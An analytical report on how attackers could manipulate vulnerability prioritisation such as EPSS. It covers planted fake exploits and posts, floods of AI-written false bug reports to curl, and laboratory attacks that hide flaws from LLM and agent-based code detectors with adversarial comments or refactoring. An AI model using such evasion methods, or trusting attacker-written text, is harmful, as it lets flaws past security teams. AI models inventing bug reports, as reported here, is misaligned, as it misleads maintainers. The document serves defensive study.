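An attacker could push 30 harmless findings from below the cut-off to the top. Everything else on the list would move down 30 places, so the findings ranked 71 to 100 would drop off this month's list. The loss is the number of exploited flaws among them. The attacker could instead hide one of the ten exploited flaws. The finding ranked 101 would take its place, and the loss would be one unless that finding is also dangerous. The table assumes it is not.

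| Where the ten exploited flaws sit | Fixed without manipulation | Fixed after 30 false alarms | Fixed after hiding one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in places 1 to 70 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Spread evenly over places 1 to 100 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| All in places 71 to 100 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Thirty false alarms can therefore do no harm, or ten times as much harm as hiding one flaw. A very good ranking loses nothing because the dangerous flaws are near the top. A random ranking loses little because it would put only 1.4 exploited flaws on the list on average, which the false alarms would reduce to about 1.0. The most fragile rankings have many dangerous flaws close to the cut-off. CVSS can easily produce such a ranking because it gives many flaws the same score.

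A count of flaws may not reflect what the attacker wants, however, because he may have a working exploit for only one of the 14 and not care about the rest. He can suppress that flaw directly or push it off the list with false alarms. If it is ranked r, he needs 101 − r false alarms above it, or six for a flaw ranked 95th and 96 for a flaw ranked fifth.

Suppressing a real flaw also has a longer effect than adding false alarms. If the team works steadily through 100 findings a month, 30 false alarms delay everything behind them by about nine days, and the attacker needs new ones next month. A dangerous flaw pushed down to 940th place waits until the tenth month, or indefinitely if more urgent findings keep arriving. It is also unlikely to get a close look there, whereas somebody has to work on the false alarms and may notice that the exploit code is fake.

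An attacker with one good exploit should usually prefer to lower the score of the flaw it uses, if he can. Raising the scores of other flaws suits an attacker who can't do that, or who wants to waste a security team's time.

### Are scores easier to raise than to lower?

Scores built on public signals are probably hard to lower, because anyone can publish a post or a supposed exploit but an outsider can't easily delete what other people have written. EPSS's third version counted Twitter posts about each CVE over the previous 7, 30 and 90 days, and recorded whether exploit code was available on GitHub. Jacobs and colleagues wrote that they did not validate the posts or filter out those from bots. Most EPSS scores are also close to zero, which leaves little room to lower them.

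Gimenez and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot modify a detected file to escape a malware detector if the changes can only increase features and the detector's score is monotone, meaning that it never falls when a feature increases. If the attacker turns x into x′, the features satisfy φ(x) ≤ φ(x′), so the scores satisfy f(φ(x)) ≤ f(φ(x′)). The same reasoning applies to a vulnerability score that only rises as public signals accumulate. An attacker cannot lower such a score by adding signals, but may find it easy to raise.

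They also prove a converse, that any detector robust against a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone one applied to suitably processed features. This restricts the form a robust detector can take, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate one exists.

Many real systems don't meet these conditions. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, explain that common malware detectors fail because they add up evidence for and against a file. Suppose one suspicious feature contributes 5 points, each harmless-looking feature subtracts 1, and the alarm threshold is 3. Adding three harmless-looking features lowers the total to 2, so the malware gets through with its suspicious feature intact. A detector that used only the largest value would still return 5, which is above the threshold.

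The drawback of a monotone score is that evidence of harmlessness can never lower it. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone detector that lost about 13% of its detection rate, and they designed theirs to avoid that loss. In vulnerability management, such a score could not fall even if someone showed that an alleged exploit didn't work.

#### Lowering a score by adding data

Measures based on proportions are an obvious weak point. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a detector that measures how often each byte value occurs in a file's readable text. The attacker can't easily remove text, but can add more to reduce any byte value's share. A vulnerability score based on the share of posts mentioning attacks would have the same weakness, because a flood of posts that don't mention attacks would lower it.

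An attacker may also be able to exploit a limit on how many documents a system reads. Alpay and Alpay's system selects a fixed number of documents for each CVE, choosing those most similar to its description. They warn that planted posts or exploit code could move a flaw's apparent risk "up or down", but don't explain how it would go down. Their results suggest one way to lower it. When they added a second model to rank documents by relevance, recall at 50 fell from 0.026 to 0.016, because the model gave high ranks to advisories that only repeated the CVE description. An attacker could presumably write such documents to displace the one that reports an attack. The system limits how many documents come from each type of source, so false posts could displace only some of the real evidence.

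The decision trees in EPSS are another exception, since ordinary boosted trees need not be monotone. An extra reference could move a flaw into a branch with a lower score. An outsider without the model would find this hard to plan, but could watch the public score to see the effect.

In the list of 1,000 findings, a flaw can also fall in the ranking while its own score stays the same. Even a perfectly monotone score does not prevent this if the team fixes only the top 100. If the team instead fixed everything above a certain score, the dangerous flaw would stay on the list, but the team would still need enough people to fix everything on it.

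#### Lowering a score without adding anything

Attackers can sometimes keep a vulnerability's score low without using false data. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the paper on the first version, acknowledges that attackers might respond to published predictions by choosing flaws that are less likely to attract notice. They can also keep their exploit private and use it sparingly, so that the warning signs never appear. This is probably the easiest way to benefit from a low score, and checking whether posts are authentic would not prevent it.

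As an insider, a software maker that writes the CVE record for its own product may lower a serious flaw's EPSS score by describing the flaw vaguely, without stating anything false.

The asymmetry therefore holds only for an outsider who wants to change one flaw's score, when the model is fixed and extra signals can only raise the estimated risk.

#### Models that read the attacker's own words

The argument is much weaker for a language model. Text can be evidence of safety as well as danger, and a useful analyst has to accept some evidence of safety. For example, a developer may truthfully comment that code is only a test and never runs in the product, but an attacker who wrote the code can add the same comment falsely. The attacker doesn't have to remove evidence of danger, because he can supply an innocent explanation for it or instruct the model to ignore it.

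Suppression should be easiest when an AI analyst examines a malicious file or web request, because the attacker wrote it and his text may be most of what the model sees. It should be harder with the official description of the gateway flaw, which he seldom writes. Inflation may need only a report that stresses what "could" happen, because language models already tend to overrate severity. Laboratory experiments have tested both predictions on trained detectors and language models.

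A designer could restore some of the asymmetry with a rule that text from an untrusted source may raise a finding's priority but never lower it. This would cause more false alarms, because honest developers' explanations could no longer lower a finding's priority either.

### When many organisations share a score

Empirical Security calls EPSS one of the industry's most widely deployed prioritisation models, with scores built into security products and used across many sectors. This wide use gives an attacker a reason to put more effort into manipulating the scores, since one false signal could affect thousands of priority lists.

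Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many users relying on the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures are correlated.

A small calculation shows what correlation changes. Suppose ten companies each have a 20% chance of overlooking a certain dangerous flaw.

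| | Ten independent scores | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies that overlook it | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one overlooks it | 89% | 20% |
| Chance that all ten overlook it | About 1 in 10 million | 20% |

For accidental errors, sharing a score doesn't raise the average number of companies exposed, and it makes it less likely that any company is exposed. A criminal who needs only one victim would therefore be better off if the companies used different scores. Sharing is worse when simultaneous failures do extra damage, as they would if the ten companies were all the banks in a country.

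A shared score helps a deliberate attacker because he can choose which flaw to exploit rather than taking one at random. If the score overlooks one dangerous flaw in five, he needs to check only about five to find one that all ten companies have ranked low. With independent scores, he would have to search again for each company, usually without access to its scores. EPSS scores are public, so he can plant a signal, check the score the next morning and adjust.

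Using a different product may not help much if it depends on the same sources. Tenable's *VPR enhancements FAQ* lists GitHub, the social network Mastodon and web articles among the inputs to VPR, its commercial priority score. Fake exploit code on GitHub could therefore mislead both VPR and EPSS, even though they were built separately. An error in the classifier that recognises exploit code for EPSS could also affect every product that uses EPSS scores.

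An attack can also carry over from one model to another when the two share no input. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real one. This often works because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this to organisations that use generative models to write, defend and test their software. If those models share a weakness, a flaw could pass through all three stages undetected. The paper also cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A second AI reviewer may therefore catch fewer faulty automated repairs than its accuracy suggests.

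*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) is more sceptical of the general worry. It examines the objection that a single algorithm is too easy to game and finds that such considerations can count for or against sharing one. In security, one argument for sharing is that many people watch a public score and its developers can correct an error for everyone at once. A shared score may also be more accurate. If it overlooks 20% of dangerous flaws and each company's own attempt would overlook 60%, giving it up would raise the average number of exposed companies from two in ten to six in ten.

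Companies can keep using the same EPSS score but combine it with facts about their own machines, such as whether a machine faces the internet and what would happen if it failed. An outsider can't change these facts by posting online. Two companies will often rank the same flaw differently as a result, so an attacker who has lowered the flaw's score still can't be sure which of them has left it open.

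## False exploit code, posts and reports in vulnerability data

If a vulnerability score depends partly on what people publish, anyone should be able to raise it by publishing false material. Ido Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, tried this on EPSS in 2024 and reported success, but his evidence is weak. A lot of false material does reach vulnerability data, but most of it seems to come from people who want money, attention or victims for their malware and have no interest in the scores.

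### An empty exploit for an old flaw

*Exploiting Trusted Systems* (Ikar, 2024) describes an attempt to raise the score of CVE-2017-1235. This flaw in IBM's WebSphere MQ, which passes messages between programs, lets a logged-in user stop a client program from working. It suited the test because Twitter users had hardly mentioned it and Ikar found no exploit code for it on GitHub.

Ikar planted Twitter posts about the flaw, which ChatGPT wrote, and a GitHub repository whose name ended in "exploit" but which held only an empty Python file. He reports that the flaw's EPSS score then rose from 0.1 to 0.14, moving it from the 41st to the 51st percentile.

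Ikar evidently gave those scores as percentages, as many websites do, so the predicted probability of exploitation rose from 0.001 to 0.0014. Out of 10,000 flaws with such a score, EPSS would predict that attackers will try to exploit 14 in the next month instead of 10. FIRST's archive stores scores as probabilities between 0 and 1, but reading Ikar's scores that way would mean a rise from 10% to 14%, which does not fit the ranks. *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, by Romanosky and Jacobs, puts a 10% score at about the 88th percentile. CVEFeed's *CVE-2017-1235* gave the same flaw a score of 0.35% in June 2025, at the 57th percentile.

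The rank moved ten points only because so many scores are close to zero. The new score was still less than a sixtieth of 0.088, the EPSS cut-off in the best-known comparison with CVSS. A team that fixes the top 10% of its list would have ignored the flaw both before and after the experiment.

### Scores that moved without an experiment

Ikar concedes that something else could have raised the score, but he thinks this unlikely because the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. His argument is weakened by the fact that a change to the EPSS model or its data can move many scores on the same day.

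Something like that seems to have happened on 17 December 2024, two days before Ikar published. The score histories in cvelogic's *CVE-2017-1300*, *CVE-2017-12170* and *CVE-2017-12233* all show a change on that date.

| Flaw | Score before | Score after | Previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-1300 | 0.12% | 0.16% | March 2023 |
| CVE-2017-12170 | 0.16% | 0.14% | June 2024 |
| CVE-2017-12233 | 0.35% | 1.95% | July 2024 |
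| CVE-2017-1235 (Ikar's, date of change not given) | 0.10% | 0.14% | More than a year earlier |

The EPSS score of CVE-2017-1300 had not changed for 21 months when it rose by 0.04 percentage points, exactly as much as the score of Ikar's flaw, with no known experiment to explain the rise. If both scores rose on the same day, a general rescoring is a simpler explanation than Ikar's experiment. CVEFeed also lists two GitHub repositories for Ikar's flaw, created in July and November 2024. If either repository was his, the empty exploit had been online for more than five weeks by 17 December, a long delay for a score that EPSS recalculates every day.

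Any lasting effect looks small too. In May 2026, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2017-1235* still listed a repository with the name Ikar had used, but labelled it "stub". The following month, Shodan's *CVE-2017-1235* gave the flaw an EPSS score of 0.6%, and Shodan's *CVE-2017-1236* gave 0.5% to a similar flaw in the same product. OpenCVE's *CVE-2017-1235* shows that the score rose nearly fourfold, to 2.3%, after version 5 of EPSS came out, but the new version raised the score of CVE-2017-1300 by almost the same factor.

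Ikar's experiment makes manipulation of EPSS plausible but does not demonstrate it, because he tested only one CVE and had no control. His employer also sells its own product for prioritising flaws. A more convincing experiment would plant signals for a random half of perhaps 200 obscure flaws and compare the two halves, since a general rescoring would affect both. Nobody seems to have run one, and the EPSS developers don't seem to have answered Ikar directly.

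### What EPSS does with exploit code now

Ikar believed that EPSS checked only whether exploit code existed, whatever its quality. He may have been wrong even in 2024. Cyentia's *GitHub* describes a classifier for separating real exploit repositories from others, and Cyentia, a research firm, supported EPSS up to version 4. If EPSS was using such a filter at the time, the empty file probably had no effect on the score, and only the posts could have changed it.

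The current filter is better documented. Empirical Security's *Finding New Exploits with A Bespoke Model* describes how the filter examines a repository's code, files and change history. Real exploit repositories tend to have few changes and little variety in their files. With a threshold of 0.90, the filter finds 81.3% of the repositories that contain exploit code, and about one in 83 of the repositories it accepts contains none.

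The company also tested the filter on fake exploits from a real attack. Criminals had spread malware called WebRAT through GitHub repositories that claimed to hold exploits for 15 CVEs. Empirical Security's *Trojan RAT* reports that the filter rated none of the 15 more than 64% likely to be an exploit. The cut-off is 87%, so EPSS counted none of them.

This is reassuring about crude fakes, but the people behind WebRAT wanted victims to run their code and had no reason to try to fool the filter. The error rate of one in 83 also comes from ordinary repositories, and someone trying to fool the filter could succeed more often. Few changes and uniform files are easy to imitate, and Empirical Security does not mention running the code to see whether it works.

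How EPSS uses social media is less clear. In March 2025, version 4 added mentions of vulnerabilities from hundreds of websites and news feeds and dropped "a handful of sources that stopped updating", according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. The announcement does not name the dropped sources, so posts on X, formerly Twitter, may or may not still count. The version 5 announcement describes improvements to the exploit-code filter but none to the handling of social signals. Critics quoted by the security company ReversingLabs complain that EPSS uses references to a vulnerability without verifying them. The filter addresses that complaint for code on GitHub but not for blog posts, which language models can write quickly.

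### Fake and malicious exploits on GitHub

Most people who publish fake exploits have other aims, such as infecting whoever downloads the code. Security staff are useful targets because their computers often hold passwords and keys to many other systems.

El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya carried out the first large survey in *Beyond the Surface* (2022). In April 2022 they downloaded GitHub repositories that mentioned CVEs from 2017 to 2021 and kept 47,285 after removing irrelevant ones. They counted a repository as malicious if it did harm beyond exploiting the named flaw, for example by attacking the computer of the person who ran it.

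They looked for three signs: internet addresses with a record of abuse, Windows programs that antivirus engines flagged for reasons unrelated to the exploit, and harmful commands in encoded text. They found at least one sign in 899 repositories, or 1.9%. Of these, 782 contained suspicious Windows programs. An earlier version of the survey reported 4,893 repositories, or 10.3%, and news coverage such as Information Security Buzz's *Thousands of fake PoC exploits in GitHub repositories deliver malware* repeated that figure. The researchers revised it to 1.9% in June 2023.

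The revised figure could still be too high, because it includes 41 repositories from another researcher's study of how many people run exploit code without reading it. It could also be too low, because the method would miss new malware that contacts an unknown address, and most malware for Mac or Linux. Popularity didn't help tell the two groups of repositories apart, since at least three-quarters of each had no stars, GitHub's version of a "like". GitHub learned of the findings in October 2022, but 851 of the 899 repositories were still online the following May.

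The same team later built a detection tool, described in *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025). In a new collection of 20,433 repositories for CVEs from 2016 to 2024, about 2.5% were likely malicious. The sample and the method both changed, so this figure is not evidence of an increase.

Malicious code is only a small part of the problem for a scoring system, because a harmless fake exploit misleads it just as well. Both surveys would count an empty file like Ikar's as clean. VulnCheck's researchers judge whether a repository holds a usable exploit, which is more relevant to scoring.

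| Survey | GitHub repositories | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Yadmani and colleagues, 2022 | 47,285 | Malicious | 1.9% |
| El Yadmani and colleagues, 2025 | 20,433 | Likely malicious | 2.5% |
| VulnCheck, to mid-August 2026 | New exploit repositories its staff reviewed | Rejected for any reason | About 55% |

*Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck rejected about 49% of GitHub repositories in the previous couple of years. The most common reason is that a repository contains no exploit, only a placeholder, a summary or a program that checks whether a machine is vulnerable. The second most common is that the exploit is a fake written by AI. Some rejected repositories are copies of other people's, so the share of false material is somewhat lower than the rejection rate. Even so, a product that treats every repository named after a CVE as an exploit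 will be wrong about half the time.

#### Fakes for new flaws

Fake exploits tend to appear when a new flaw is in the news. CVE-2026-55200 is a flaw in libssh2, a library for encrypted connections. Someone published a valid proof-of-concept the day after the flaw was disclosed, and AI-written imitations followed. One that Peterson examined waits for the attacked machine to connect back, as a real exploit might. But it can't reach the flaw, because that requires sending data in a particular encrypted form and the program doesn't encrypt anything. According to Peterson, people often make such fakes to spread disinformation, attract attention or improve their CVs.

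A supposed exploit for CVE-2026-41940, a flaw in the web-hosting software cPanel, contained an encoded program that downloaded malware onto the user's own computer. In an older case, someone took a scanner that VulnCheck had written, added a function that downloaded malware, and put it back on GitHub.

The timing of these fakes limits the damage to rankings. If a score registers only whether an exploit exists, a fake has no effect once a real one is public. A fake can affect the score more when no real exploit exists, or when a product counts repositories. Someone who wanted to inflate a score would therefore choose a flaw that had drawn little attention, as Ikar did. Surveys of GitHub as a whole are a poor measure of how often that happens.

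#### From GitHub into security products

Fake exploits have entered commercial vulnerability data by accident. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) traces 49 malicious repositories, many of them posing as exploits, to one group of attackers. Two security services, Feedly and Vulnmon, automatically listed several of the repositories because of their names. The listings made the repositories look more respectable, which helped the attackers find victims. The group also faked popularity by using dozens of accounts that gave one another stars.

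The attackers sought passwords and keys and collected more than 390,000 credentials, apparently for WordPress sites. Most of these had probably already been stolen by other criminals, who then checked them with the group's tool. Some of the repositories held an exploit that probably worked, with malware hidden in a 45,000-line setup file. Such a repository is dangerous to run but is still good evidence that an exploit exists, so a malware filter should sometimes reject a repository that a filter for false signals accepts.

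Peterson writes that many commercial products import exploits from GitHub without checking them. VulnCheck sells checked data, so it benefits from that claim, but the two listings that Datadog found support it.

### Invented reports to curl

False bug reports waste time even before a flaw is scored. The best-documented case is curl, the data-transfer tool whose developers received a batch of findings from Anthropic. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has written about the problem for years.

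Stenberg's talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), analyse one report that an AI had invented. The faulty function it described did not exist, the crash had never happened, and the output from a debugging tool was made up. Someone still had to check the report, which was polite and confident.

curl was getting three or four security reports a week in September 2025, and nearly 600 had arrived in just over six years, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. CoClaw, a website that collected his figures, adds that only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. At a rate of one genuine flaw in 20 reports, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each vulnerability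 it confirmed.

LWN, a news site about free software, reports that several remedies failed. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project then stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The bounty programme had paid more than $100,000 since 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. curl also moved its reports from the bug bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called this a mistake and moved them back to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

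By the autumn, the problem had shifted from the quality of reports to their number. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* in October that reports made with AI were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026 mentions about ten new reports a day, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier, and 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. At 1.5 hours each, ten reports would take 15 hours of work a day. The real figure is probably higher, because Stenberg finds that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones.

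Since 26 October 2026, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the volume of reports forced the change. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Outsiders can now help assess minor flaws and write fixes, but attackers can also read about those flaws before a patch exists. The change seems sensible because so few reports are serious.

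Ten days later, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that the service rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium, so exaggerated severity was not the problem. The findings came with code to reproduce them and, in many cases, a suggested patch. But by the time of VulnCheck's count, curl's developers had judged more than half of the findings they had published not to be vulnerabilities.

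#### Carelessness, money and sabotage

Some of the people who sent false reports to curl probably believed a language model's output, but others deliberately deceived the project to get paid. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice about the end of the bounty, in which the project complains that rewards led people to "make up 'problems' in bad faith".

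The quality of the reports improved after curl removed the reward, as one would expect if the money had been attracting poor ones. But AI models also got much better at finding real flaws in the same months, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

An attacker could also flood a project with reports so that its developers miss one about a flaw he is exploiting. In the curl case, there is evidence of bad-faith reporting for money, but not of flooding to hide a flaw. Such flooding would be hard to recognise because an attacker's false report looks like a careless person's. Investigators would need other evidence, such as accounts that act together or a burst of reports just before an attack. The effect on developers is much the same whether the false reports are malicious or careless. An attacker might now prefer to report real but trivial bugs, since these take longer to dismiss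 than invented ones and nobody would ban him for reporting them.

#### When a false report becomes a CVE

A false report does more lasting damage once it has a CVE number, because scanners and scoring systems then treat the flaw as real. Curl's developers test the reporter's code, agree on a severity and work out a first patch before they publish anything. Other organisations that issue CVEs may check less, and NIST no longer analyses most of the records that reach its database. A language model can also write a plausible fake exploit from the description of a flaw, whether or not the flaw exists, which could make a bogus CVE appear independently confirmed.

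The CVE programme can mark a bad record as rejected. Until version 4, in March 2025, EPSS still scored rejected records, so a withdrawn CVE could have a probability of exploitation.

### Fake attacks on sensors

Outsiders can also add entries to logs of attempted attacks, though these logs seem more trustworthy than posts or bug reports. Anyone on the internet can send a request that matches a known attack pattern to many machines at once. The logs would accurately record these requests, even if the sender never meant to break into anything. This is an inference from how the sensors work, not a recorded case.

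A small amount of false traffic might create a false label. According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one day of activity within the 30-day period counts as exploitation. The developers could ignore flaws that only a few sensors had detected, but they would lose many real cases. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* cites a 2024 study by Cyentia and FIRST in which fewer than 5% of exploits reached more than 10% of organisations.

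It would be much harder to change the scores usefully with false labels. The labels affect the model only when the developers retrain it, and version 4 stayed in use for 15 months. Its data included evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, so a few false cases would make little difference unless they all shared some unusual feature. Version 4 also added reports of malware and detections by security software on individual computers. An outsider can't produce those just by sending web requests, but could run the same security software on their own machine and attack that machine.

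Lists of exploited flaws could react sooner than EPSS, because they can add a flaw as soon as someone accepts the evidence. When that evidence comes from a decoy, how easily an attacker can fake it depends on the type of decoy. A simple one only imitates a vulnerable program, so it may log an exploit that would never work. VulnCheck uses real vulnerable machines, so its staff can check whether an attack succeeded. To fool them, an attacker would need a working exploit, and by using it on the decoy he would have actually exploited the flaw.

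## Laboratory attacks on trained detectors of flaws and malware

Detectors that inspect code or files are more exposed to manipulation than scores built on public posts, because the attacker may have written what they inspect. Researchers have fooled such detectors by altering the code or file (evasion) and by planting examples in the training data (poisoning). Most experimented on research models and public datasets, but one well-known attack succeeded against an antivirus product that customers were using.

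### What a detector can learn from names and word counts

Developers usually train a code detector on thousands of functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), each labelled as vulnerable or safe. The detector can learn any pattern that separates the two groups, even one unrelated to security. Suppose many of the vulnerable functions handle network messages and use the name "buf" for their storage space. A detector could score well by relying on that name, but might then miss the same flaw in a function that used a different name.

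*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) lists variable names, method names and formatting among the details that falsely correlate with the vulnerable label. Some detectors avoid the problem with names by replacing each one with a neutral placeholder such as VAR1 and adding a graph of how data moves through the program. These detectors can still learn other false correlations.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, tested how well a detector can score using such cues. They trained a simple model on word counts alone, which omit the order and structure of the code. On BigVul, a widely used dataset, it reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. On DiverseVul, it scored only 0.11, compared with 0.48. A detector can therefore score well on some datasets without analysing what the code does, though this doesn't prove that the best detectors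 work that way.

They also examined 300 functions labelled as vulnerable. Only 151 were vulnerable, and even an expert could not have recognised any of those 151 from the function alone. For example, a function that divides by a number it receives will crash only if another part of the program passes it a zero. A detector that sees one function at a time and still scores well is probably relying on something other than the flaw.

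Malware detectors can have a similar weakness. Many are static, meaning they examine a file without running it, so they can block a program before it starts. Their features include the file's size, its number of sections and the text it contains. EMBER, a public dataset for training these detectors, has 2,351 features per file. Text common in harmless programs can make a detector more likely to classify a file as harmless, even if the program never uses that text.

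### Hiding flaws from code detectors

A meaning-preserving change alters the text of a program but not what the program does. Simple examples are renaming a variable, adding a comment and inserting "dead" code that never runs, none of which removes a flaw. Some companies automatically scan every proposed code change and block any that the scanner flags, so an attacker who wants to add a flaw has a reason to look for meaning-preserving changes that get it past the scanner.

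Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested six language models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. They computed strings of characters that pushed a model towards the answer "benign", using ten example functions and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model whose internal calculations they could read. They reused the strings unchanged on the six target models. For each function, they made five edited versions, with a string in a variable name, a comment or another place where it should not affect the running program.

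| Model | Flaws detected in the original code | Flaws also detected in all five edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 41.2% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 0.1% |

The attack worked on GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini even though outsiders can't inspect either model. In one comparison, a computed string in a comment hid 92% of the flaws that the model had detected, while random characters hid 13%. An odd comment from an honest developer would therefore seldom hide a flaw from these models.

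The last column assumes that the attacker can try all five edits and keep the one that works. A single edit hid between 11% and 28% of the flaws that GPT-5-mini had detected. Sun and colleagues compiled a subset of 1,434 functions and found that renaming broke about 9% of them, but they did not run the programs. They also acknowledge that the strings often look unnatural, so a human reviewer or a tool that checks coding style might notice them.

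Some of these detectors performed poorly even before the attack. GPT-5-mini called 54% of harmless functions vulnerable, and CodeAstra, a model specialised for finding flaws, called 70% of them vulnerable. All six models also had to judge each function on its own, and Risse and colleagues found that this is rarely enough to recognise a flaw. Some of the correct answers that the attack reversed may therefore have been little better than guesses.

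#### Edits that expose a flaw

Edits that an attacker has not tuned to a detector can hide flaws from it or help it find them. In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 565 vulnerable files in four programming languages and gave the results to 15 models. In 7.5% to 10.7% of cases, depending on the dataset, the model missed a flaw after rewriting that it had found in the original. In another 6.4% to 8.1%, the model found a flaw that it had previously missed. Li and colleagues suggest that rewriting can remove misleading surface cues.

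The average effect was therefore small, and an attacker who can't test his edits on the same detector could make his flaw easier to find.

Virtualisation was the most effective method, with a success rate of up to about 80% on the C and C++ files. It replaces part of a program with instructions in an invented language and adds an interpreter to run them. GitHub Copilot and Codex, two commercial coding agents, found more flaws than most of the plain models, but virtualisation still caused them to miss some. However, a maintainer would probably ask why a contributor had sent such strange code.

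Strange code may also make a model more likely to report a flaw. The results above required the model to name the right type of flaw. When any report of a flaw counted, rewriting the code seldom lowered detection and often raised it. Giving variables meaningless names raised one Qwen model's detection rate from 39% to 80% on a set of C programs. A scanner that blocks code on any warning could be harder to fool this way, but it might also block a lot of harmless code.

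#### Ordinary refactoring and current agents

Current agents can search a whole program and run it, so they don't have to guess from one function. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, required agents to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable program but not the patched one, so guessing correctly that a function was vulnerable was not enough.

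Researchers noticed that an agent's success could change from one version of a program to the next, even when both contained the same flaw and did the same thing. In Mongoose, a networking library, the agent found the flaw before a developer moved two function calls into separate files, but after the move it followed false leads until its budget ran out.

Zhu and colleagues then collected 21 common kinds of edits from real projects, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. A language model applied these edits to vulnerable programs without being given the locations of the flaws. The researchers kept only edited programs that passed the project's tests and gave the same outputs as the original on inputs from 48 hours of automated testing. They also confirmed that the original attack still worked.

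Across nine combinations of model and agent software, average success fell from 32.8% on the original programs to 19.1% on the edited ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, it fell from 63.3% to 36.8%, and to 20.0% when three kinds of edits were combined. In most of the failures the researchers examined, the agent stopped early and submitted an input that triggered nothing. Quadrupling the budget did not close the gap. In another test, the agent could rewrite the code before searching it. Even when it knew which kind of edit had been used, rewriting raised its success by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 25.9 points after simpler edits such as renaming.

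The researchers propose these edits as a defence, since a software owner could use them to slow down attackers' agents. But a malicious contributor could use them to hide a flaw from the owner's agents, even without access to the owner's model, and the edits would look like routine maintenance.

The size of the effect is less certain. The team used only programs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had already found the flaw. If success varies by chance between versions of a program, this choice favours originals that happened to suit the agent, so almost any edit would appear to lower its success rate. Some edits had a similar effect when the researchers applied them in reverse, which is consistent with this explanation. Most of the reported success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that the team tested only about ten programs, three times each. Selection probably doesn't explain the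 whole effect, because combined edits did more damage than single ones and models not used in the selection also did worse on edited programs.

### The Cylance bypass

The best-known attack on a malware detector in commercial use dates from July 2019. Two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, analysed CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. They found it was biased in favour of a popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had marked some of the game's files as safe, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

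The researchers added text from the game's main program to the end of malware files. This greatly improved the files' scores without changing how the malware ran. They found that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the bypass as "universal", and its own tests gave a success rate of 50%. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives both that figure and the researchers' rate of about 85%. Even the lower figure is serious because, although finding the bias took expertise, anyone who had the text could add it to a malware file without rewriting the program.

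The attack exploited the weakness that Herzog and colleagues describe, in which signs of harmlessness cancel signs of danger. Three days after the researchers published, Cylance released a fix that removed the features easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the specific text used in the attack from working but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to evade detection.

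#### Beyond added text

The format of Windows programs lets attackers change them in many places. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) notes that they can extend a file's headers, add sections or fill unused gaps without breaking the program. They can also automate the search for a combination of changes that evades detection. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) simulates such an attacker with MAB-malware, a system that learns by trial and error which changes get a file past a detector.

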